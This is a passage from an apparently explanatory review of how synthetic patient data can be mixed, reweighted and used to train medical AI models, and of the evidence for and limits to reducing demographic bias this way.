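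Pairing puts each case once in each group, so every disease becomes equally common in both. This is harmless when the groups differ by income and the record already contains the relevant medical facts, but it is a mistake when they differ by sex and a disease affects 20% of men and 5% of women. Pairs can also vary the wording of a note instead of the patient's identity, to counter stigmatizing language.

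For heart attacks, a target of equal numbers of men and women would make 50% of the generated patients women, while a target that matched US data would make 39% women. When nobody set the mix, 7% of the patients GPT-4o generated were women.

No single target suits every characteristic. Pairs seem best for details that should not affect care, such as insurance status. True frequency is better for age and sex, which often change the odds of disease. A developer can combine it with equal numbers overall so that small groups still provide enough examples. Li and colleagues' proposal does not specify a target.

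### Reweighting patients who already exist

A developer who already has a set of patients can change the mix without generating any more. Each patient gets a weight:

weight = target share / current share

Suppose group A has 8,000 patients and group B has 2,000, and the target is half from each. The weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for patients in A and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for those in B. During fine-tuning, a mistake on a patient from B counts four times as much as a mistake on a patient from A. Including four copies of each patient in B has the same effect on the balance. Agent Hospital's doctors do not adjust any parameters, so there is no obvious way to apply these weights, and the developer would change the number of patients instead.

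The same formula works for combinations of characteristics. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, applied it to a million fictional Koreans published by the chip company NVIDIA. These are not patients, but the arithmetic is identical. The researchers sorted them into 204 cells by sex, age band and province, and measured their distance from official statistics:

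distance = ½ Σ |share in the synthetic data − official share|

This distance is the largest possible error in the share of any subgroup made up of these cells. For the same synthetic people, it was 1.81 percentage points against the population register for April 2026 and 0.56 points against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The register and the census have different dates and count different people, since only the register includes Koreans living abroad. A developer who reports that a set of patients "matches the population" should therefore state which population and its date.

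Official statistics often give the distribution of each characteristic, such as sex or income, but not how the characteristics combine. Developers can then use raking, which adjusts the patients' weights to match the statistics for one characteristic, then the next, and repeats until all of them match. Raking does not guarantee that the combinations are correct. For instance, if 500 of 1,000 patients are women and 500 have low incomes, the number of women with low incomes could be anywhere from 0 to 500.

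Weights also cannot add patients who are missing. None of Song and Hong's 204 cells was empty, but Baichuan, one of the Chinese models described earlier, wrote no cases about ethnic minorities. When a group's current share is zero, its weight is undefined, so the developer has to generate those patients.

### When the records undercount illness

Correcting the number of patients in a group does not correct their recorded diagnoses. Suppose 10% of people are ill in both group A and group B, but doctors test B less often, so the records include 90% of the cases in A and only 60% in B. The first two columns of figures in this table describe the original records, and the last two compare ways of increasing group B to 8,000 patients.

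| | A, records | B, records | B, copied fourfold | B, generated at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Ill | 800 | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| Labelled ill | 720 | 120 | 480 | 800 |
| Ill but labelled healthy | 80 | 80 | 320 | 0 |
| Labelled illness rate | 9% | 6% | 6% | 10% |

Copying makes the two groups the same size but leaves B's rate at 6%, so an agent would still learn that the illness is a third less common in B. It also turns 80 wrong labels into 320.

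A developer who knew the true rate could try to repair B with weights alone, by weighting its 120 recorded cases to make up 10% of the group. But the 80 undiagnosed patients would still be labeled "healthy", and their weight would rise too. With the two groups weighted equally, about 13.8% of B would actually be ill, and the agent would still see people labeled "healthy" who had symptoms of the illness.

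The strongest argument for a generator that starts from the disease is that it solves both problems. The program decides that a patient is ill before the LLM writes the symptoms, so the label does not depend on whether a doctor ordered a test. If the developer sets the illness rate to 10% in both groups and generates 8,000 patients for each, both groups have 800 ill patients with correct labels.

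The 10% has to come from somewhere other than the records. The recorded rate is

recorded rate = true rate × share of illness that the records capture

A recorded rate of 6% is equally consistent with a true rate of 10% with 60% of cases recorded, a true rate of 12% with half recorded, or a true rate of 6% with none missed. No amount of data from the same records can distinguish between these possibilities, because none of it includes the missing diagnoses. If the true rate in B were 6%, setting it to 10% would add 320 ill patients too many and could teach the agent to overdiagnose that group.

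One way to find the true rate is to test a random sample of people, whether or not a doctor has suspected the illness. With an accurate test, about 860 people from group B would be enough to estimate a 10% rate to within two percentage points. Such data are scarce. Chen and colleagues had usable national surveys for only 15 of their 89 diseases. Xing and Gouliev used a reference table with 18 conditions and five racial categories, but one category was "Other/Missing", which is not a patient group that a developer could aim for.

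A hospital faces the same difficulty if it uses synthetic patients to adjust an LLM to its own population. *Framework for bias evaluation in large language models in healthcare settings* (Templin et al., 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) recommends this kind of calibration before an audit. The hospital specifies the population it serves and has the LLM generate patients, typically repeating each prompt 20 to 30 times. Analysts compare the generated patients, including their combinations of characteristics, with real clinical data, and clinicians review a sample. If the patients do not match the data, the hospital can fine-tune the LLM on more suitable cases or have clinicians correct it.

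Templin and colleagues acknowledge that generating patients may not directly reveal bias in the model's predictions, so they recommend testing its advice separately. The comparison data can also be biased. If the hospital in the example calibrated the LLM to its own records, a perfect match would give illness rates of 9% in group A and 6% in group B, and the model would have learned the effects of unequal testing.

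## Does training on controlled synthetic patients reduce bias?

Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same agent on the same number of synthetic patients from the same generator. One copy would get the generator's default mix of patients, and the other a mix the developers chose. The researchers would then compare how often each copy missed illness in each group of real patients. If the second copy had a smaller gap between groups without missing more illness overall, the improvement would be due to the chosen mix.

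The closest studies each leave out part of this test. Patient-Zero controlled the mix of patients but reported no comparison between patient groups. Most studies that did compare groups either trained language models on altered versions of existing cases or used smaller models for scans and tables of measurements.

### Simulated hospitals

Li and colleagues proposed controlling the mix in Agent Hospital as future work, so their own results don't test it. Patient-Zero is the nearest thing to a trial by the same team. Lai and colleagues generated 60,000 patients with 98 diseases and used this dataset to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, five in this case, and a program gives each answer a reward r. Each answer then gets an advantage:

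advantage = (r − average reward of the five) / standard deviation of the five

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Training on synthetic patients raised accuracy on MedQA from 61% to 85%, about the same as training on real records did. On 200 medical questions from MMLU, another collection of exam questions, it raised accuracy from 69.5% to 83%. Training on real records raised it to 85.5%, which is only five more correct answers.

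These gains could have occurred whether bias fell, stayed the same or grew. For example, if one patient group appeared in 10% of the MedQA questions, accuracy could have fallen from 61% to 58% for that group and risen to 88% for everyone else, and overall accuracy would still be 85%. Lai and colleagues warn that synthetic patients could amplify biases in the medical sources used to create them, and they recommend safety tests before anyone uses a model trained on such patients.

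GRPO also has a weakness that could limit what extra patients achieve, as Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *EQPO*, point out. If all five answers are right, or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that patient. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a probability p of being right, this happens with probability

p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵

That is about 9% of cases for patients whom the model diagnoses correctly 60% of the time, and about 59% for patients whom it diagnoses correctly only 10% of the time. A developer who adds patients from a badly served group would therefore get less training from each one. Similarly, Agent Hospital's case base stores fewer patients from a group that the agent often misdiagnoses.

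### Language models trained on altered cases

Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on counterfactual versions of difficult cases from the medical journal JAMA. Each case has four possible answers. The researchers removed cases about pregnancy and women's health, and cases that already stated an ethnicity. In the remaining cases, they varied the patient's gender (male, female or unstated) and ethnicity (five groups), but kept the correct answer the same.

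They fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 1,409 of these examples, balanced by gender and ethnicity, and tested it on other altered cases. The table shows how much the model's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the case stated a gender or ethnicity.

| Patient in the case | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Man | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| Arab | −1.0 | +5.5 |
| Asian | −3.5 | +2.5 |
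| Black | +2.5 | −2.4 |
| Hispanic | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| White | −3.5 | +1.5 |

Benkirane and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduced gender bias but increased ethnic differences in some respects. The accuracy gap between women and men shrank only from 1.6 points to 1.0, and the model became less accurate for both than for patients of unstated gender. The gap between the ethnic groups with the most and least accurate answers grew from about 6 points to about 8. Black patients went from the group with the most accurate answers to the group with the least accurate.

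Chance could explain much of this. The figures for ethnicity differ in steps of about half a point, which suggests roughly 200 test cases per group, so a difference of 2.5 points is about five cases. If stating an ethnicity randomly changed 20 of 200 answers from right to wrong or wrong to right, a net difference of four or five cases would be typical. Only the 5.5-point difference for Arab patients is clearly larger than that. The experiment is a good reason to check every group after correcting a bias in one, but it is weak evidence that fine-tuning fixed one bias or caused another. The results are relative to patients without a stated identity, so they also don't show whether overall accuracy rose or fell.

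The researchers trained a second copy to write explanations and measured how far its wording leaned towards language typical of women or men. For female patients, one score fell from 3.02 to 0.13. In cardiology, however, the masculine lean grew from −1.24 to −1.94. These scores measure style, and care could be equally good or bad whichever way the explanations lean.

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, trained models to give a patient with a stated identity the answer they would get without one. They did this in five steps:

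1. A teacher model, Google's Gemini, answers a medical question that mentions no gender, race or ethnicity.
2. A program picks these characteristics at random, and the teacher adds them to the question.
3. The model in training answers the altered question twice.
4. A program measures which of the two answers is closer in meaning to the teacher's. The closer one becomes the preferred answer, w, and the other the rejected answer, l.
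5. Training reduces the loss

−log σ( (β / |w|) log π(w) − (β / |l|) log π(l) − γ )

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities the model gives the two answers, |w| and |l| are their lengths in tokens, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constants β and γ set how strongly the model must favour w. The loss is small only if w, the preferred answer, is more probable per token than l by a clear margin.

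Training on about 1,500 questions reduced the differences in how four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered for different patient groups. The researchers tested the models on written cases about pain treatment, referrals and scans, and on statements about patients that they took from earlier research on triage. For each yes-or-no question, they recorded the largest difference in the model's probability between any two patient groups. Before training, one medical model, OpenBioLLM, had differences of more than 15 percentage points on 6 of 10 treatment questions, including one of 35 points. Accuracy on 500 questions about biomedical research showed no major decrease after training.

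This result is more encouraging than the JAMA experiment because the improvement appeared across several models and tasks. But the preferred answer was whichever of the two more closely resembled Gemini's, and Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the fairer one. The models may have become less biased partly by imitating a stronger model. To check this, the researchers had each model act as its own teacher, and bias still fell, though slightly less. They did not compare their method with simpler rebalancing, and they tested it only on invented patients.

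Their method also uses the answer given when no identity is stated as the standard for every patient. This suits questions where gender and race are irrelevant, and the researchers stress that this must be checked for each question. Like a counterfactual audit, the method doesn't detect when a model recognises a disease only by the symptoms more common in men.

Other kinds of training can work against such a correction. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), which covers general rather than medical models, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made models more helpful but increased their bias. Part of the cause was that the reward model, a program that scores answers, gave scores that depended on the identity in the question. Comparing answers to both versions of a counterfactual pair reduced the bias and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. Some failures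 appeared only when models wrote freely, so multiple-choice tests missed them. The JAMA experiment measured accuracy with multiple-choice questions, and many of the questions in Poulain and colleagues' tests allowed only yes or no.

Synthetic patients could avoid the problem with the reward model, because the developer knows each patient's disease and can reward the correct diagnosis directly. The children's triage experiment suggests that training on LLM-written patients can make a model steadier, though it did not compare different mixes of patients.

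### Reweighting real patients

Developers can also give small groups more influence during training without inventing anyone. Dai and colleagues did this with models that read medical images and explain their diagnoses in words. They divided each answer's advantage by a factor that is larger for groups that are common or already well served:

factor for a group = √(number of patients) × average reward

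The new method applies a similar factor to each dataset. Suppose one group is 100 times as large as another and the model does equally well on both. Ordinary GRPO would give the small group about 1% of the influence on training, and the new method would give it 1 / (1 + √100), or about 9%.

The researchers trained and tested the models on seven collections of real images, including chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin. They compared their method with ordinary GRPO and with resampling, which trains the model more often on patients from small groups. This table gives gaps in percentage points and accuracy in per cent.

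| Model and method | Gap in miss rates | Gap in positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3-8B, GRPO | 10.4 | 16.6 | 76.6 |
| QoQ-Med3-8B, resampling | 6.8 | 32.2 | 77.5 |
| QoQ-Med3-8B, new method | 5.5 | 22.7 | 78.7 |
| MedGemma-4B, GRPO | 6.5 | 22.4 | 80.0 |
| MedGemma-4B, resampling | 6.7 | 23.8 | 80.8 |
| MedGemma-4B, new method | 6.7 | 11.7 | 81.8 |

Training on controlled synthetic patients did not lower accuracy in either model, but the gain in fairness depends on the measure. In QoQ-Med3, the gap in miss rates between groups almost halved, but the gap in the reliability of positive results grew. Resampling also narrowed the gap in miss rates in QoQ-Med3, but it led to a much larger gap in reliability. In MedGemma, the reliability of positive results became more equal across groups but the gap in miss rates barely changed, so a developer who wanted equal miss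 rates would have little reason to use the new method with that model.

This experiment used no synthetic patients, but it provides a baseline for judging them. If a hospital already has data on real patients from every group, a developer who adds synthetic patients should show that they work better than reweighting the real data.

### Synthetic scans

Researchers have tested synthetic patients more directly in medical imaging. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, studied a model that detects COVID-19 in slices of chest CT scans. They trained an image generator to follow prompts stating a patient's age, sex and diagnosis. They then used it to make 40,000 slices, 2,000 for each combination of two sexes, five age bands and two diagnoses (COVID-19 or normal).

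The researchers tested the detection model on real scans from ten groups defined by sex and age. They scored it by the correlation between its predictions and the true diagnoses, which is 1 for a perfect model and about 0 for random guessing.

| Training data | Average score | Score in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| A balanced subset of the real slices | 0.73 | 0.20 |
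| All real slices plus 40,000 synthetic ones | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic slices first, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The model did best when it was trained on synthetic slices first and real ones afterwards. When the researchers instead mixed the 40,000 synthetic slices with only 500 real ones, the model got worse, apparently because it learned the peculiarities of the synthetic images.

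Ibrahim and colleagues also compared two patient mixes, so their study comes closest of these to the ideal experiment. In some runs, the first stage used synthetic slices with the same patient mix as the real data. These models scored about 0.12 lower than those that started with the balanced mix, even though the set matched to the real data was larger. Both sets came from the same generator, so the mix is the most likely cause of the difference.

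However, the balanced set also had equal numbers of sick and healthy patients in every group, so some of its advantage could come from balancing diagnoses rather than groups. The generator's control over age was also loose. When a separate program estimated the age band of synthetic patients, its estimate matched the prompt only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its estimate of sex matched about 85% of the time.

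The comparison with real data is less sound than the comparison between mixes. The generator was trained on 62,829 real slices that were not used to train the detection models that learned only from real data. The researchers' description of their data split also suggests that the test scans came from this set. If so, the synthetic slices could have carried information about the test patients into training. The claim that 585 real slices can replace more than 58,000 therefore needs a test on patients whose scans were not used to train the generator.

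A second imaging study, *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), reports a similar benefit for a model that estimates age from ultrasound images of the neck arteries. Adding synthetic images of patients aged 44 or younger and 60 or older improved the estimates for both groups, which were scarce in the real data. Because estimating age is not a diagnosis, this shows only that synthetic images can help with patients who are rare in the training data.

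### Synthetic rows in a table

Many hospital models use columns of measurements rather than text or images. In *Generative AI Mitigates Representation Bias and Improves Model Fairness*, Micheletti, Marchesi and colleagues (2023) built CA-GAN to generate such data. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates synthetic patients, another classifies patients as real or synthetic, and each improves by competing with the other. They used records of 7,535 intensive-care patients, 3,343 with dangerously low blood pressure and 4,192 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

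They tested fairness only on the sepsis patients, about 11% of whom were Black. A model predicted whether a patient's last lactate measurement would exceed a critical level, a warning sign in sepsis. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with high lactate than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

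With only real training data, the AUC was 0.65 for Black patients and 0.70 for White patients. The researchers then added enough synthetic Black patients to make the two groups equal in size. The AUC for Black patients rose to 0.69, a statistically significant improvement, while the AUC for White patients and for all patients combined stayed at 0.70. All the test patients were real.

This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the generator was necessary. Micheletti and colleagues compared CA-GAN with SMOTE mainly to see which produced more realistic data. SMOTE is a simple method that creates a new patient by taking values between those of two similar real ones. They don't describe comparing how well the two methods reduced the gap between Black and White patients. Duplicating the real Black patients' records might also have closed the gap.

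Kumar and Rose (2026) made this comparison with simulated patients in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*. They created 5,000 patients in two groups of different sizes and trained three common types of model on them. To compensate for the imbalance, they tried a GAN, SMOTE, copies of existing patients, and weights of the kind described earlier, which gave both groups the same total influence. They repeated each setting 1,000 times and tested the models on 6,000 new simulated patients, half from each group.

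When the measurements predicted the outcome the same way in both groups, every method only added noise, because what the model learned from the larger group already applied to the smaller one. When the relationship differed between groups, weights, copies and SMOTE all raised the AUC for the smaller group, and the GAN helped much less. None of the methods improved sensitivity as consistently as they improved AUC. Kumar and Rose also tested the methods on data from real heart-failure patients, where the effect on fairness depended on the type of model and on how closely the test patients resembled the training patients.

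A GAN learns only from the patients in its training data. If that data includes few patients from a group, the GAN may reproduce chance patterns in the sample as if they were medical facts. An LLM can draw on medical knowledge from outside the dataset, so in principle it could add information the dataset lacks.

Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025), in *FairTabGen*, gave GPT-4o 200 real hospital records and asked it to generate more, with instructions about fairness. Black patients made up 49% of the synthetic data, compared with 18% of the real data. The researchers trained a model on the synthetic patients alone to predict who would stay in hospital for more than four days, then tested it on real patients. They measured fairness by the average change in a prediction when the patient's race changed, and by the difference between the shares of Black and White patients predicted to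 have a long stay.

Both fairness measures improved, the first from 0.042 to 0.025 and the second from 0.065 to 0.001, but the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.64. A model that predicted long stays at random would score perfectly on both measures, so better scores mean little when accuracy drops this far. Nagesh and colleagues also caution that the altered racial mix affects the second measure. Their baseline results suggest that logistic regression, a much simpler model, is a better option. Trained on real records, it scored 0.00 and 0.02 on the two measures, with an AUC of 0.78.

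### From these models to agents

A small model that predicts lactate learns only from the patients in its training data, so adding synthetic Black patients can noticeably change what it learns about Black patients. An LLM's pretraining text already covers every large patient group. Its problem may be a false association, such as the link between men and heart attacks, and a few thousand new cases have to outweigh what it learned from far more text. The gains in sepsis and CT scans therefore don't indicate how much an agent would improve.

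The order of training also differs. In the CT experiment, the best model learned from synthetic patients first and real ones last. An LLM learns first from ordinary text, which contains biases, and a developer adds the synthetic patients at the end. Training on real records last could correct the generator's mistakes, but it could also bring back the errors that doctors made by testing some groups less than others.

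These experiments all changed a model's parameters or built a new model, so they apply even less to Agent Hospital's doctors, which learn only by storing cases and rules. They don't show whether a balanced case base leads to fairer advice. A developer could test that fairly easily by giving the same LLM two case bases with different mixes of patients and comparing its advice.

One lesson that does apply to agents is that balancing the training data is not enough to make a model fair, because the result also depends on the model, the measure and the order of training. The table compares the main studies on the points that matter most for judging a corrected agent.

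| Study | Training data | Tested on | Effect on fairness | Overall accuracy | Compared with simpler rebalancing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Synthetic patients with a controlled mix | Exam questions | No group comparison reported | Rose | No |
| Benkirane and colleagues | Altered published cases | Altered published cases | Gender gap slightly smaller, ethnic gap larger | Unclear | No |
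| Poulain and colleagues | Questions with random identities | Written cases | Differences shrank in all four models | No major decrease | No |
| Dai and colleagues | Reweighted real images | Real images | Depended on the model and measure | Rose slightly | Yes, with mixed results |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Balanced synthetic scans plus real ones | Real scans | Worst group improved | Rose | Yes, and synthetic scans did better |
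| Micheletti and colleagues | Real patients plus synthetic Black patients | Real patients | AUC gap fell from 0.05 to 0.01 | Unchanged | Not for fairness |
| Kumar and Rose | Simulated patients plus GAN patients | Simulated patients | Small benefit at best | Unclear | Yes, and simpler methods did better |
| Nagesh and colleagues | Synthetic records from GPT-4o | Real patients | Both measures improved | Fell sharply | Only as an added step |

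## Where does control of the patient mix fail?

A developer can generate the intended number of patients from each group and still train an unfair agent. The facts about those patients may be wrong, their characteristics may be combined in the wrong proportions even when the totals are correct, or the LLM may keep the associations it learned in pretraining. A better generator could fix some of these problems, but others come from gaps in what anyone knows about real patients.

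### A biased source of medical facts

Both Tsinghua systems take facts about diseases from Baidu Health. Li and colleagues used its entries on symptoms, test findings and treatments, and Lai and colleagues added a second Chinese medical database. They chose these sources because medical experts write or review the entries. Expert review catches plain mistakes, but the experts learned from trials, textbooks and records that describe some groups poorly. Patient-Zero also combines its Chinese sources with categories such as African American and Hispanic, and those sources are unlikely to contain much detail about these groups.

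An encyclopedia often gives one description of a disease for all patients. Suppose studies of a heart condition included three men for every woman, and 90% of the men but only 50% of the women had chest pain. The encyclopedia would report the average, 80%, and a generator using it would give chest pain to 80% of its female patients. An agent that relies on chest pain would then miss 20% of the synthetic women but 50% of the real ones. Generating more women would not help, because they would have chest pain at the same 80% rate.

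Quality checks could make this worse. Patient-Zero requires certain symptoms and prohibits certain combinations, so a realistic female patient without chest pain might fail its checks. Recorded disease frequencies have a similar weakness because they are too low for any group that doctors undertest, as in the earlier example with 8,000 and 2,000 patients.

*Beyond Privacy* (2023) offers the best reply, arguing that developers can generate fair data from unfair data by building a fairness requirement into the generator. This works when the developer already knows the right rule. For example, a generator can make scans independent of income even if the two are linked in every hospital record. But developers can't learn women's actual symptoms from a rule. Researchers have to study women with the disease, including those whom doctors initially failed to diagnose.

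### Right totals, wrong combinations

None of the nine characteristics that Patient-Zero's developers checked differed significantly from its target. To get one overall result, Lai and colleagues combined the nine p-values with Fisher's method:

X = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

If the generator matched its targets exactly, X would average 18. The nine p-values give an X of about 11.8. An exactly matched generator would produce a value at least that large 86% of the time, so the combined p-value is 0.86. This is not the probability that the generator matches its targets.

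A sample of 200 patients also can't prove a match, since it could miss large errors. To show that the share of Hispanic patients, for example, was right, the researchers would have to choose a tolerance in advance, such as two percentage points, and sample enough patients to rule out a larger error. About 1,200 would be enough if the observed share were on target, and the full dataset has 60,000.

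Each of the nine tests covers only one characteristic, so they would not reveal wrong combinations even in a huge sample. If the program drew income and ethnicity independently, it could produce far too few low-income Hispanic patients and still pass all nine tests.

Comparing disease rates in 5,000 generated patients does not settle the question. Everyone in the lung disease comparison smoked, so the difference between old and young smokers could arise even if the generator did not take smoking into account. The liver disease comparison left out people with obesity alone or drinking alone, so it cannot show whether the generator combines the two risks correctly.

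Bias can also appear only in certain combinations of demographic traits. For example, GPT-4o-mini's urgency ratings differed by sex for White patients but not for Black patients. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests LLM agents for discrimination, varies race and gender together to catch such cases.

A program can get combinations of characteristics right by drawing them in sequence, such as ethnicity first, then income given ethnicity, then disease given both. But this requires statistics for each combination, and the number of combinations multiplies with each added characteristic. Patient-Zero's categories for age, sex, ethnicity, income and location produce 324 combinations, and its 98 diseases bring the total to almost 32,000. Its 60,000 patients would average about two per combination. A developer would have to concentrate on the combinations that affect illness or care, and would need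 data on real patients to identify them.

### Groups that nobody listed

Patient-Zero's long list of patient characteristics includes education, occupation, diet and even whether the patient prefers modern or traditional medicine, but it omits insurance, housing, disability, sexual orientation and the need for an interpreter. Some of the largest effects in the audits involved these omitted characteristics, including the extra mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients and the higher urgency ratings for homeless children.

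If no synthetic patient needs an interpreter, the agent gets no examples of treating such patients, and any bias affecting them from pretraining is likely to remain. Broad categories can also hide groups. Patient-Zero uses three age bands, so a healthy 70-year-old and a frail 95-year-old both count as elderly.

Balancing one characteristic can widen the gap between groups that differ in another. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on professional biographies written by people. They used equal numbers from each of 28 professions but did not balance women and men within them. After training, the gap between women and men in how reliably the model recognised their profession rose from 10.3 to 13.2 on their measure. The result comes from one small model outside medicine, but a developer who balances diseases without balancing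 sex within them could have the same problem.

Adding a characteristic to the program is easy, but finding out how common it is and how it affects illness is harder, and no list of characteristics will ever be complete. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) discusses a method by Hashimoto and colleagues that does not need a list. It trains a model to improve its performance for whichever people it might serve worst, without information about their group. Wyllie and colleagues object that these people may not belong to the disadvantaged group the method was meant to protect.

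That seems tolerable in medicine, since a misdiagnosed patient needs help whatever their group. The bigger problem is that the synthetic patients the agent serves worst may just be badly written, so developers would have to look for the agent's failures among real patients.

### Race as a switch

A counterfactual pair that changes only "White" to "Black" varies race as if it were independent of everything else about the patient. In real life, race goes together with income, neighbourhood, exposure to pollution and past treatment by doctors. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it is a mistake to define discrimination as the effect of changing the race of "otherwise identical units".

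Such changes rest on a formal assumption called modularity, which is that altering one cause in a model leaves the other causal relationships the same. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Machine Learning*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this assumption fails for sex, because many of its supposed effects are part of what being a man or a woman means in a society.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of children in old, badly maintained housing have harmful levels of lead in their blood, compared with 2% of other children. If half of Black children and a tenth of White children live in such housing, the overall rates are 11% and 3.8%. Training on a pair of records that state the housing and differ only in race correctly teaches the agent that housing matters and race does not. If the records leave out housing, the same training teaches it that Black and White children have equal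 risk, which is false on average. The agent should ask about housing, but changing only the race in a record does not teach it to ask.

Kohler-Hausmann also argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an act, as "cruel" does. On this view, a measured difference in advice cannot establish discrimination by itself. We also need an account of what race is in a particular society and of what fair treatment requires there.

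Defenders of counterfactual pairs can reply that the pairs test something narrower, which is whether changing one word changes the advice. An auditor can change the race stated in a text and keep everything else fixed, which nobody can do with a person, and the text is all the LLM receives. If the LLM recommends less pain relief when "White" becomes "Black", and race has no bearing on the treatment, the advice is wrong under any theory of race.

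Social scientists take a similar approach to studying the effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this approach as predominant and ask whether such an effect is equivalent to discrimination. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that the approach merely justifies convenient assumptions, because researchers still have to explain what people perceive when they perceive race. The objection also applies to LLMs. In the Gemma models described earlier, an internal feature that responded to "Black" also responded to cocaine use and gunshot wounds, so changing one word can change much more inside the model. However, this is a reason to use pairs in an audit, because they can reveal whether those associations affect care.

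Names are harder to interpret because, as *AgentFairBench* reports, names that signal race also signal social class and familiarity, so a difference in treatment is a response to all three. Auditors can partly separate these signals by using several kinds of cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) states the patient's race and sex in one version of a case and gives only a name in another. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in triage, changes gender with and without changing the name. It also swaps one Black woman's name for another, which shows how much the advice varies when race and gender stay the same. One of its gender swaps produces an unlikely patient, "Keisha, 59-year-old male".

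*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids assuming modularity by using backtracking counterfactuals, which describe what earlier circumstances would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. A generator could apply this idea by changing neighbourhood and income along with race. But the right advice for the two patients might then differ, so the developer could no longer test fairness by checking whether the answers agree. The developer would also need data on how these circumstances occur together. Simple word changes are therefore better suited to audits, and to training on details that should never affect care, than to designing a whole patient population.

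### Patients who are too tidy

Lai and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is "idealization bias", meaning that its synthetic records are more complete and orderly than real ones. On a five-point scale, physicians gave the synthetic records an average of 4.00 for completeness and the real ones 3.15. One physician complained that a real record mentioned stopping a drug for three days without naming the drug. Physicians asked to guess whether a person or an AI had written each record often mistook the messy real ones for AI output.

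Training on tidy data could be unfair because missing information is unlikely to be spread evenly across groups of patients. A patient who rarely sees a doctor, or who has to speak through an interpreter, may have a less complete record. Suppose an agent is right for 95% of patients with complete records and 75% of those with incomplete ones. If 20% of the records in Group A and 50% in Group B are incomplete, the agent will be right for 91% of Group A and 85% of Group B. Training on equal numbers of complete records from both groups would not close that gap. MedQA scores would not reveal it either, because the exam questions are also tidy.

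Some evidence from medical images suggests that synthetic patients lack important detail. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnostic models trained on 5,000 real chest X-rays with models trained on 5,000 synthetic ones, testing them all on 500 real X-rays. The models trained on synthetic images did worse on most conditions, with an AUC 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones did not consistently improve performance. Ibrahim and colleagues had more success with CT scans, perhaps because they balanced the patient groups and trained on real scans last.

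After the LLM has written a case, a program could make the synthetic record less tidy by deleting test results, shortening the history or inserting contradictions, without changing the correct diagnosis. It could also add the kind of slanted wording that sways agents. Patient-Zero already makes some patients reserved, upset or long-winded in conversation. However, real records are needed to set a realistic amount of missing information for each group.

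Another option is to build synthetic patients from real records, as FairPlay does. Rao and colleagues report that it improved one measure of accuracy in predicting deaths by up to 21% and markedly narrowed the gaps between groups. But a generator that copies real records can also copy their missed diagnoses. The realism of the two approaches is hard to compare because the field has no standard test for it. Of the 59 studies of LLM-generated medical data that Rao and colleagues reviewed, only 44% had people assess the results.

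### Repeated training on generated data

Agent Hospital's generator does not train on its own patients, so it has no feedback loop of this kind. A loop could start if developers fine-tuned the generator on earlier synthetic patients, or if AI-written notes entered the records that train later models. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had already put generative AI into their clinical work, according to figures cited by He and colleagues.

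A slight imbalance can grow because each model learns from the exaggerations of the one before. Suppose each generator samples at a temperature T below 1 and the next one learns the resulting proportions exactly. The odds that a patient is a man then become

odds after n rounds = (starting odds)^(1/Tⁿ)

At a temperature of 0.7, a population that is 53% men would be about 62% men after four rounds. *Data Feedback Loops* reports that, more generally, how much bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like random samples from its training data. A generator that keeps writing the typical patient does not produce such outputs.

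He and colleagues found a larger shift when they trained a series of X-ray generators, each only on images from the one before. The share of women fell from 47% in the real images to 31% after four rounds, and the patients' ages bunched around 60. In a related experiment, models learned to write X-ray reports from those written by earlier models. The share of reports that described the X-ray as normal despite a serious abnormality rose from 13% to 40%.

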